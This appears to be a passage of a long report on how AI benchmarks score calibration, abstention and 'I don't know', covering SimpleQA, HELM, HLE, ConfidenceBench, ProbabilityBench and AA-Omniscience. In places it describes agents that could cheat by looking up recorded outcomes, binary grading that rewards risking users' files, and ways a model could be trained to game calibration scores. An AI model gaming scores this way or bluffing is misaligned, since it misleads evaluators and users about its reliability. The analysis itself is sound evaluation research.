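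Kalai and colleagues find that WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives any credit for abstaining. Language models grade its replies from 1 to 10. A poor response that does not help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4, and a fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" rarely helps a user solve the problem, so it may well get a 3 or 4 and rank below an answer that is partly made up. HELM converts the scale so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, which would give the abstention 0.22 or 0.33 and the flawed answer 0.44 or 0.56.

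Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the rubric and say only that it "may" be so. The graders also receive a checklist for each request, which could widen the gap. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a table from credible sources comparing the digital economies of Hungary and Indonesia, and the first item on the checklist is whether the reply includes such a table. A model would pass that item if it filled the table with invented figures and fail if it admitted it had no reliable ones.

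Model graders can also reward bluffing on questions with a definite answer. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes mark long, incorrect mathematical answers as correct. Xu and colleagues found this problem in Omni-MATH, whose original grading instructions led graders to hallucinate on long wrong answers. The researchers replaced the instructions and averaged the verdicts of three models.

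Three of the *Nature* article's four authors work or worked at OpenAI, including the two who chose the benchmarks. The company has an interest in the argument because its newer models abstain more, which lowers their accuracy. Anyone can check the scoring rules, so the choice of benchmarks is the part most open to doubt. Kalai and colleagues defend that choice by noting that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's own announcements and Stanford's 2025 AI Index all report results on several of the same tests. However, the article describes the leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, ten months before it was published.

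*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, by a single author at Amazon, reports the same result for four older benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. It also considers wrong answer keys. An earlier audit found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions. When the key is wrong, a model gets the point for repeating the mistake and nothing for declining because no option looks right.

### How the choice of metric reverses a ranking

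SimpleQA is useful for showing the effect because its grader sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its creators did not intend accuracy to be the headline figure, according to Kalai and colleagues, but developers often use it as one. The first three rows below are Kalai and colleagues' results for the two OpenAI models compared earlier, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, and the other rows are derived from those results.

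| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 43% | 21% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |
| Net score, in points per 100 questions | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions when an error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

On accuracy o4-mini wins by 4.6 percentage points. On every other measure of quality in the table it loses, mostly by a wide margin. Per 100 questions, it attempted about 61 more than GPT-5-mini, and ended up with 4.6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. Setting the two scores equal gives the penalty at which the ranking flips:

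16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L, so L = 4.6 ÷ 56 ≈ 0.08

So o4-mini stays ahead only if the penalty for an error is less than about a twelfth of the credit for a right answer. A penalty of that size would suit a user willing to act on an answer with an 8% chance of being right.

The higher accuracy doesn't mean that o4-mini knew more, either. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. This difference in accuracy and the one under the usual prompt are both statistically significant, so the models' ranking reverses when both of them guess.

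Both of GPT-5-mini's net scores are negative, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat it with 0. Using figures that SimpleQA's creators published, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* finds that eight models from 2024 all scored below 0 on both measures too. GPT-4o ranked second of the eight on accuracy, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, but sixth on net score. That put it below Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5.1% right but attempted only a quarter of the questions. With a 2-point penalty for each error, the two models that abstained most took the first two places, and o1-preview, the most accurate model, dropped from first to fifth.

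These reversals show why a high net score should be reported with the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Claude 3 Sonnet came first at the higher penalty but answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly, too few for most people to want to use it as a reference work.

### How HELM lost its calibration scores

Stanford's HELM once measured calibration across most of its tests. When HELM launched in November 2022, Bommasani, Liang and Lee listed seven metrics for its 16 core scenarios (tasks in a particular setting) in *Language Models are Changing AI*. The metrics were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured all seven on the same tasks so that the other six would not become "second-class citizens to accuracy".

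HELM took each model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. For 14 of the 16 scenarios, all except the two that asked for summaries, it computed expected calibration error with ten bins and the accuracy of the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, which is one point on a risk-coverage curve. HELM gave all 30 models, from 12 providers, the same kind of prompt. This mattered especially for calibration, because Bommasani and colleagues found that changing the prompting method could reverse the relationship between accuracy and calibration.

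Stanford released a slimmer version of HELM, *HELM Lite*, in December 2023. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain that they dropped robustness and fairness because those scores had closely followed accuracy, and a search task because it was expensive to run. They dropped calibration because many newer models did not expose token probabilities through their APIs, the interfaces through which other programs query a model. They did not argue that calibration had become less important or that it duplicated accuracy.

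The same obstacle soon changed how HELM read models' answers. Earlier versions could determine a model's choice on a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the options. Many recent APIs, such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, do not provide token probabilities, so HELM switched to having the model write out a letter, according to *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs HELM. The written letter is enough to mark an answer right or wrong but includes no confidence value.

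By March 2025, when HELM Capabilities appeared, the main leaderboard had no calibration metric. It ranked models by their average score on five benchmarks, four of which used a form of accuracy, while WildBench used its own score. Xu and colleagues give reasons for choosing these benchmarks, such as how recent they are and whether top models already score close to the maximum, but don't say why they left calibration out.

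Closed APIs, the reason from 2023 for the loss of HELM's original method, probably still applied to many of the 22 models. They are a weaker explanation for Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek v3, whose weights are public. The method also faced a further difficulty because HELM Capabilities had models reason in writing before choosing an option on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and Damani and colleagues found that reasoning first raises the probabilities of the final words. Even with both problems, the later leaderboard could have asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error next to its accuracy figure.

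Averaging accuracy scores also means that a little guessing can decide a close contest. In the first HELM Capabilities ranking, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 0.679 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 0.674. Suppose a model had abstained on 45 of GPQA's 448 four-option questions. Guessing at random instead would on average add 11 right answers, which raises its GPQA score by 0.025 and its overall score by 0.005, as much as the gap between first and second place. (This is only an illustration, and nothing in the published results suggests that either model owed its place to guessing.)

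HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available but will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Researchers can still use the software to measure calibration in their own work.

### Benchmarks at recent model launches

Many of the tests that developers now quote at launches give a task to an agent, a model that acts through software, for instance by running commands or clicking buttons. The designers of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, moved away from binary grading. The benchmark has 108 tasks, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that a person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task.

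The first OSWorld marked each task pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) argues that this works for short tasks but is too coarse for long ones, since an agent that makes no real progress gets the same mark as one that completes most of the task but misses a final check. Tasks in the new version have 27.25 checkpoints on average, and the evaluator compares the final state of the computer with all of them. Most of the checks are programs that inspect files and settings. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and their judgments account for 11.53% of the total score.

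Researchers can then report two figures, which *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses 82 of the tasks, defines as follows, with each task scored from 0 to 1:

Partial = 100 × (sum of task scores ÷ number of tasks)
Binary = 100 × (tasks with a score of exactly 1 ÷ number of tasks)

Neither figure gives separate credit for declining. An agent that recognises at the start that it can't do a task leaves the computer as it was, so it earns little or nothing on either figure. An agent also wouldn't normally earn anything for telling the user which parts it left undone, because the marks depend on the state of the computer.

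Partial credit changes an agent's incentive to take risks partway through a task. Suppose an agent has met 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints and knows only one way to attempt the last three. The attempt has a 20% chance of success, and failure would damage a file and lower the task score to 0.5. Under Partial, stopping scores 0.89 and the attempt averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the agent should stop. Under Binary, stopping scores 0 and the attempt averages 0.2, so the agent should take the risk. A developer who wants a high Binary score therefore has reason to prefer an agent that risks damaging the user's files.

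Terminal-Bench (jobs done by typing commands), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) seem closer to ordinary binary grading. In their basic designs, credit depends on passing a task's tests, giving the correct final answer, or finishing a level, so an agent that gives up would earn no more than one that tries and fails.

### When right or wrong is enough

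There is a reasonable case for grading some tasks this way. A program either passes its tests or it doesn't, and a note about uncertainty won't fix a broken one. Liang and colleagues similarly marked down correct answers in the wrong format because, while a human reader might not mind, another program that had to use the output would fail.

This reasoning holds when L, the error penalty from the previous section, is close to 0. If a company runs every proposed fix through thorough tests and discards the failures, for example, a wrong attempt wastes only some computing time, so the agent should try everything. Mathematics with a reliable automatic proof checker is similar. Binary grading also suits an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, since abstentions hide ability. GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% on SimpleQA, and nearly 6 percentage points higher when Kalai and colleagues told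 it to guess.

The case for scoring agents only by their pass rate is weaker when their work is hard to check. SWE-bench takes its problems from real software projects and uses tests to decide whether a fix works, but a project's maintainers may have no such tests when a new problem comes in. Suppose two agents each solve 60 of 100 problems. One submits faulty fixes for the other 40, and the other reports that it could not solve them. Both score 60%. Maintainers using the first agent have to review 100 fixes to find the 40 faulty ones, while those using the second receive 60 working fixes and a list of 40 problems to solve themselves. An evaluator could distinguish the two agents by publishing the number of faulty fixes next to the pass rate, without changing what counts as a pass.

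## Which benchmarks ask a model for a probability?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) requires a confidence figure with every answer and reports calibration error next to accuracy. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025. They wanted a harder test because leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to HLE's 2,500 questions. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest have short answers that a language model checks against the answer key.

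### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' official leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) has each model give its final answer and a confidence estimate together. Like ECE, HLE's calibration error compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers, but it squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. If two groups of equal size have gaps of 0 and 40 points, ECE is 20 points and HLE's measure is about 28.

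When HLE was released, every model tested had accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. The 22 models now on the leaderboard with accuracy below 10% have similar calibration errors, between 69% and 89%.

The best models have improved a great deal since then. The table shows the two highest accuracies on Scale's board in late November 2026, followed by six results from Scale that the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* listed on 1 May. The last column, added for comparison, shows the error each model would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer, which is about 100 minus its accuracy.

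| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second-highest accuracy | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 95 |

If a model always claims certainty, its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises, so some of the improvement since 2025 would have happened even if models had kept claiming certainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is only about 3 points lower than it would be if the model always claimed certainty. By contrast, the second-place model has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points, so its average confidence can't be higher than about 67%.

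Scale ranks models by accuracy, although it calls calibration an important metric. If it ranked them by calibration error, the second-placed model would come first, the model in 20th place (20.3% accuracy, calibration error of 34) would come second, and the current leader would tie for fourth. Two entries, including the recent Sonnet 5.5, have no calibration error listed. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page also puts accuracy first, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 55.5%.

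One ranking that does use the calibration figure is the Risk Index, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced in late 2025. It averages six tests, one of which measures miscalibration on HLE. The other five cover risks such as help with dangerous biology and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Cutting a model's calibration error by 6 points would improve its index by 1 point, so a developer could easily offset poor calibration with better results on the other tests.

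### How the choice of questions affects HLE's figures

HLE accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. This filter makes the models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 60% confidence and gets 600 right. If HLE kept only the 400 questions the model got wrong, its accuracy on them would be 0% and its confidence still 60%, a calibration error of 60 points. The effect should be strongest for the models used for filtering and weaker for later models, so it probably accounts for part of the very high calibration errors at launch.

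Mistakes in the answer key add to the problem, because they make confident, correct answers count as wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check the questions, answers and accompanying explanations. They confirmed 668 items as sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the full set, the revisions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's calibration error from 40 to 32 and GPT-5.2's from 45 to 36. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amounts, about 8 and 10 points respectively, which suggests that the marking changed while the models' confidence hardly did. On the questions whose wording or answer the team had revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

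The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. It also used answers from several leading models as supporting evidence when checking the key. Experts made the final decisions, but the corrected key may still be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

The measured error also depends on the exact procedure. For the original questions, Zhai and colleagues report an error of 40 for Claude Opus 4.6, while a February 2026 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figure of 46. Zhai and colleagues used the official prompt and formula but left out questions with images and averaged accuracy over five attempts per question. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore mean little if their scores come from different sources.

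HLE's makers maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which they last updated on 17 September 2026. A few days later they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

### ConfidenceBench and its private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench to measure calibration in the first place, and they rank models by Brier score. They wrote 200 four-option questions and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 in each of four categories:

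- Spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as someone turning over a mug that has a marble inside and a hole in the bottom.
- Mathematics questions need several exact steps, so one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book, for instance the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions concern things like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

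Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its choice was right. A human volunteer did the same once, with internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Five models did worse than the random-guess baseline of 0.1875.

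The volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same Brier score, although Gemini answered more questions correctly. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. If it had given every answer 82.7% confidence, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by about 0.04. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 with constant confidence, so varying confidence improved that score by about 0.10. Recognizing which categories were harder accounts for about half of the volunteer's improvement. A respondent with the volunteer's accuracy in each category (88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial questions, 56% in word lookup and 28% in unknowable questions) who gave those figures as their confidence would score 0.157. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the comparison shows how a Brier ranking intended to measure self-knowledge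 can also reward a model for answering more questions correctly.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. At the top of the ranking this rests on a difference too small to show at three decimal places. Their comparisons within model families are more informative. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Larger models also did better than smaller ones of the same generation, although newer models weren't always better than older ones.

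On the unknowable questions, strong models usually gave 25% confidence but picked the right option much more than 25% of the time. Some options must therefore have been more plausible than others. The models were guessing, but their confidence was too low for how accurate their guesses were.

Some models also declined to answer word-lookup questions, mostly because they would not reproduce text from copyrighted books. The researchers treat these refusals as random choices at 25% confidence, which carry an average penalty of about 0.1875. A refusal therefore scores the same as honest ignorance, even though the model may know the word.

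A developer could train a model to move up this ranking by exploiting the loophole in the Brier score that Tan and colleagues describe, but the accuracy figures that ConfidenceBench also publishes would reveal this.

### Tasks whose true probabilities are known

Each answer in HLE and ConfidenceBench is either right or wrong, which makes it hard to judge a single probability. If a model gives a company a 10% chance of defaulting on its debts and the company defaults, the model may have misjudged the risk, or the risk may really have been 10%.

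*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about invented worlds. The three worlds concern whether reviewers accept a research paper, whether a company defaults within a year, and whether an AI agent has hidden a confidential tag in a report's identifier.

1. They define a set of underlying factors and how likely each combination is.
2. A fixed rule turns each combination into a yes or a no.
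3. A program writes a short memo that reveals only some of the factors.
4. Several combinations fit the same memo, and some lead to yes while others lead to no. The total probability of those that lead to yes, divided by the total probability of all that fit, is the exact chance of a yes.

One memo describes a healthcare business with strong cash flow but limited access to new loans, and the exact chance of default is 12.3%. The model doesn't see this number or the rule. In the main comparison, it gets 25 other memos with their outcomes and has to work out how the features relate to default.

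The evaluators then measure how far the model's probability q is from the true probability p with a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 only when the two are equal:

KL = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

For the healthcare memo, a reply of 10% has a KL divergence of about 0.003 and a reply of 50% about 0.32, whether or not the company defaults. If an evaluator had only the outcome, and the company defaulted, the 10% reply would get a Brier score of 0.81 and the 50% reply 0.25, so the much worse estimate would get the better score.

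An exact probability also makes it possible to separate a model's avoidable errors from uncertainty that no one could remove. Ordinary scores penalize even a forecaster who knows the true chance of default for every memo, because the outcomes will still often be surprising. KL divergence leaves out that unavoidable uncertainty. It also identifies a model that reports the overall default rate for every company. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, like Model C in the earlier example, but its KL divergence stays above zero because the model ignores the memos.

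Dai and colleagues also use the known probabilities to catch cheating. Agents with access to the recorded outcomes could look them up and reach 100% accuracy. But "will default" is a poor prediction for a company with a 12.3% chance of default, even if it did default in that run. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy fell below the best achievable from the memos.

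They also tested the measures themselves. One measure of calibration across subgroups showed an error even when they gave it the true probabilities, because the limited number of outcomes contained random variation. On real data, an evaluator could not tell this error from a fault in the model.

Dai and colleagues compared eight generative models, which write text, and eight decision models such as Jev, which directly produce probabilities for a decision. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on paper reviews, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two worlds. Decision models offered most of the best combinations of cost and quality.

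The model has to estimate real-world probabilities here, and these estimates hardly test whether it knows a given fact, which is the report's other question. A model could estimate default risks well and still invent a stranger's birthday with full confidence. A KL divergence above zero also doesn't prove poor judgment, since 25 examples may be too few for anyone to work out the rule. With more examples, Jev's estimates improved for paper reviews and credit risk but changed little for hidden tags.

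### Forecasting tests

Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench ask for probabilities of future events. The answers don't exist at test time, so a model cannot have seen them in training. Evaluators wait for the outcomes, compute Brier scores and rank the models against human forecasters who answered the same questions.

The disadvantage is that each question again has only one outcome. Suppose one forecaster knows that the true chance of each event is 50% and another always says 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of only 0.1² = 0.01 per question, while luck makes the difference on a single question vary by about 0.1 either way. Evaluators need around 400 independent questions for the average gap to be twice as large as the typical effect of luck on that average. They need more when the events are related, as many real events are, such as when two questions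 are about the same election. ProbabilityBench would show the same 10-point error on a single memo.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparing models with people is fair only if both answer the same questions at the same time, or if the evaluators adjust for difficulty.

Benchmarks can also ask a model to forecast its own performance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures and solved nine. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported an average of 77% confidence that they would succeed, but they succeeded on 31% of the tasks.

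### How the request for confidence changes the result

All these scores depend on how the evaluator asks. As noted earlier, Llama 3.3 improved greatly on SimpleQA when it gave three candidate answers with probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark of stated confidence, which found that prompt design substantially affected calibration across models. Their own test uses a scale that describes 25 as the value for a random guess, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. A scale without that hint might have produced a different spread.

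Evaluators also have to decide how to handle replies that give no number. ConfidenceBench substitutes 25%, because leaving these replies out would inflate the scores of models that decline on the hardest questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how well agents answer questions from documents, leaves them out of its calibration table. In one condition, this excludes only 4 of Claude Fable 5's 122 answers, so the effect there is probably small. The two rules could produce quite different scores for a model that often gives no number.

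The timing of the request can matter too. HLE and ConfidenceBench ask the model, while or after it answers, how likely its answer is to be correct. Yax and colleagues ask before the model answers, because they want to test whether it can tell that it knows something. A model that has already written an answer could instead be judging how convincing that answer looks.

### What a score from one subject can show

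GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration differed widely between two tests. In the audit of document questions, it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), it judged whether portraits were real, and its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, which on its own would suggest that the model is well calibrated.

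That second figure can also hide errors, because it is a signed average, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. Among the newest models in the portrait study, average confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it would help a user only a little in deciding which judgments to check. The two studies also used different prompts and measures, so subject matter may not explain the whole difference between their results.

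Using the same method each time, Yax and colleagues trained their ten models on one of five question sets, covering science, medicine or arithmetic, and then tested them on all five. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on new kinds of arithmetic question. On science and medicine, the same models' confidence was more closely related to how consistently they picked an option than to whether the option was right. Models trained on science or medicine showed this pattern in every test, including on new topics from their own dataset.

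The researchers also measured how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more the models' confidence reflected consistency instead of accuracy. During training, confidence came to reflect consistency first. The ability to predict accuracy developed later and stayed limited to questions similar to the training questions.

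Yax and colleagues propose that the models learned two things. First, they learned to detect how concentrated their own preferences among the options are, which works for any question but can't reveal an error that a model makes consistently. Second, they learned how well they do on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could by watching them. Yax and colleagues call the second a form of implicit contamination, because the model has in effect learned its results on the test topics without seeing the test questions.

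Suppose a model picks its preferred option 90% of the time in two subjects and reports 90% confidence in both. Its accuracy is 90% in the first subject but only 60% in the second, where it has learned some common errors. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0 in the first subject and 0.30 in the second, and an evaluator could not tell from the first result that the model is poorly calibrated in the second subject.

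A developer could also train a model to estimate its chance of answering HLE-style questions correctly, which could lower its HLE calibration error without making its confidence more reliable elsewhere. Keeping the questions private, as ConfidenceBench does, doesn't fully prevent this, because training on other questions of the same four kinds might be enough. To find out whether calibration carries over to other subjects, an evaluator has to test subjects far from those the model trained on and report the results for each subject separately. This is difficult for commercial models because developers seldom disclose what they trained them on.

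Yax and colleagues tested fairly small, compressed models on questions the models had to answer without reasoning first. Calibration may transfer further in larger models that reason. ConfidenceBench gives some reason to expect this, since larger models and more reasoning effort generally went with better Brier scores. But those models were also more accurate, which also improves Brier scores.

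## Which benchmarks give credit for "I don't know"?

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, counts abstentions separately from errors. Human annotators wrote the questions, and each has one short answer. A grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

SimpleQA's creators used these grades for more than accuracy. One of their figures is the share of attempted questions that a model got right. Another is the F-score, the harmonic mean of that share and accuracy, which simplifies to

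F = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

The F-score only weakly discourages guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top, so it raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-5-mini's F-score on SimpleQA is about 23%, so any guess with a better than 12% chance of being right would help it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) notes that SimpleQA's creators also suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer.

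Developers nevertheless often quote SimpleQA accuracy, probably because they don't have to choose a penalty and the figure looks like those from other benchmarks. Even Jackson and colleagues, whose main score penalises errors, also report accuracy so that readers can compare the results with those from other tests.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. Their benchmark originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They produced the questions largely automatically:

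1. They collected facts from authoritative and recent sources, such as official documentation.
2. GPT-5 turned the facts into questions with a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number.
3. It then revised or discarded ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.
4. They tried the questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult.

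The model must answer from memory, without web search. The prompt's instructions are to give only the answer, or to be clear that it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model grades the reply. One question is about the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and the grader should mark 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted.

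The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the net score on a scale from −100 to 100, so the confidence threshold is 50%. Partial answers get zero points.

The grading instructions treat some hedged guesses as abstentions. In one example, the question is who proposed a certain thought experiment, and the model answers that it is not aware of who did but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Carl Ginet, yet the reply counts as not attempted. A model can therefore offer a useful guess this way without risking a penalty, but it gets no credit for the guess.

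Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, whose base is only the questions the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

### The first results

Artificial Analysis' launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (16 November 2025), reported that only three models, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, gave more right answers than wrong ones. The table shows how some of the models got their scores. It also includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led the ranking when VentureBeat reported on a later version of the company's overall index. The fourth, fifth and last columns and the scores marked "about" are derived from the published figures.

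| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained or partial | Net score | Score if an error costs half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% | 6% | 13 | 34 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | just above 0 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | about −6 | 5 |
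| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | about −10 | 14 |

Claude 4.1 Opus scored about 15 points higher than GPT-5 because it gave far fewer wrong answers, although it also gave fewer right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, also outscored GPT-5, although it was less than half as accurate.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led even though it rarely abstained. It answered so many more questions correctly than the other models that its correct answers far outnumbered its errors. A model can therefore get a high net score either by answering many questions correctly or by abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong.

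A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that no real model came close to declining everything, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, so that a model with half its answers right and half wrong would score 25. That would lower the confidence threshold from 50% to about 33%. It would also reverse the order of Haiku and GPT-5, as the last column shows.

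The benchmark's questions had to be hard for leading models, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often the models are wrong on everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favour models from the same family, although GPT-5 itself did poorly. Rankings varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

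### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

The hallucination rate alone can make a model with very little knowledge look like the best. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, when GPT-6 Astra led the net score with 44, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. MiniCPM5-1B has about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Grok 4 has 3 trillion, according to Elon Musk.

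A model that small can't store many of the facts the benchmark covers, so it must have declined most of the questions to get only 1% wrong. If it answered 2% correctly, then out of 1,000 questions it would get 20 right, get about 10 wrong and decline 970. Its net score would be 1. It would be unlikely to mislead anyone, but nearly useless as a source of facts.

A model can also have a higher hallucination rate than another while giving fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 81% for GPT-5, but it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. Gemini's rate is calculated over fewer questions because it answered more of them correctly.

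### The latest results

Artificial Analysis released a new version, v1.1, with 3,000 questions in October 2026. Its scores are not comparable with the old ones. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected faulty questions, and added new ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists the three leading models on each measure, with their reasoning settings in brackets:

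| Rank | Net score | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Command A+, 14% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, and its net score implies that it got 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right) is therefore about 69%. Fable would overtake Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.54 points.

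Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't know. But it can't have answered more than about half of all the questions correctly, because higher accuracy at that hallucination rate would have put it in the top three on net score.

The leading models are much better than those of late 2025 at both answering correctly and declining when they don't know the answer. When the benchmark launched, the lowest hallucination rate was 26%, and the model with that rate answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Carbon's hallucination rate is less than half that, and it answers more than half of the questions correctly, even though the company had removed the easiest ones.

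### How much abstention counts in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis ranks models by its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and its non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. VentureBeat reported that each had a weight of 6.25% in version 4. The benchmark's total weight has therefore risen from 12.5% to 15%, even though its hallucination rate now counts for less.

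The net score doesn't enter the Index. On the Index's 100-point scale, AA-Omniscience contributes

10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

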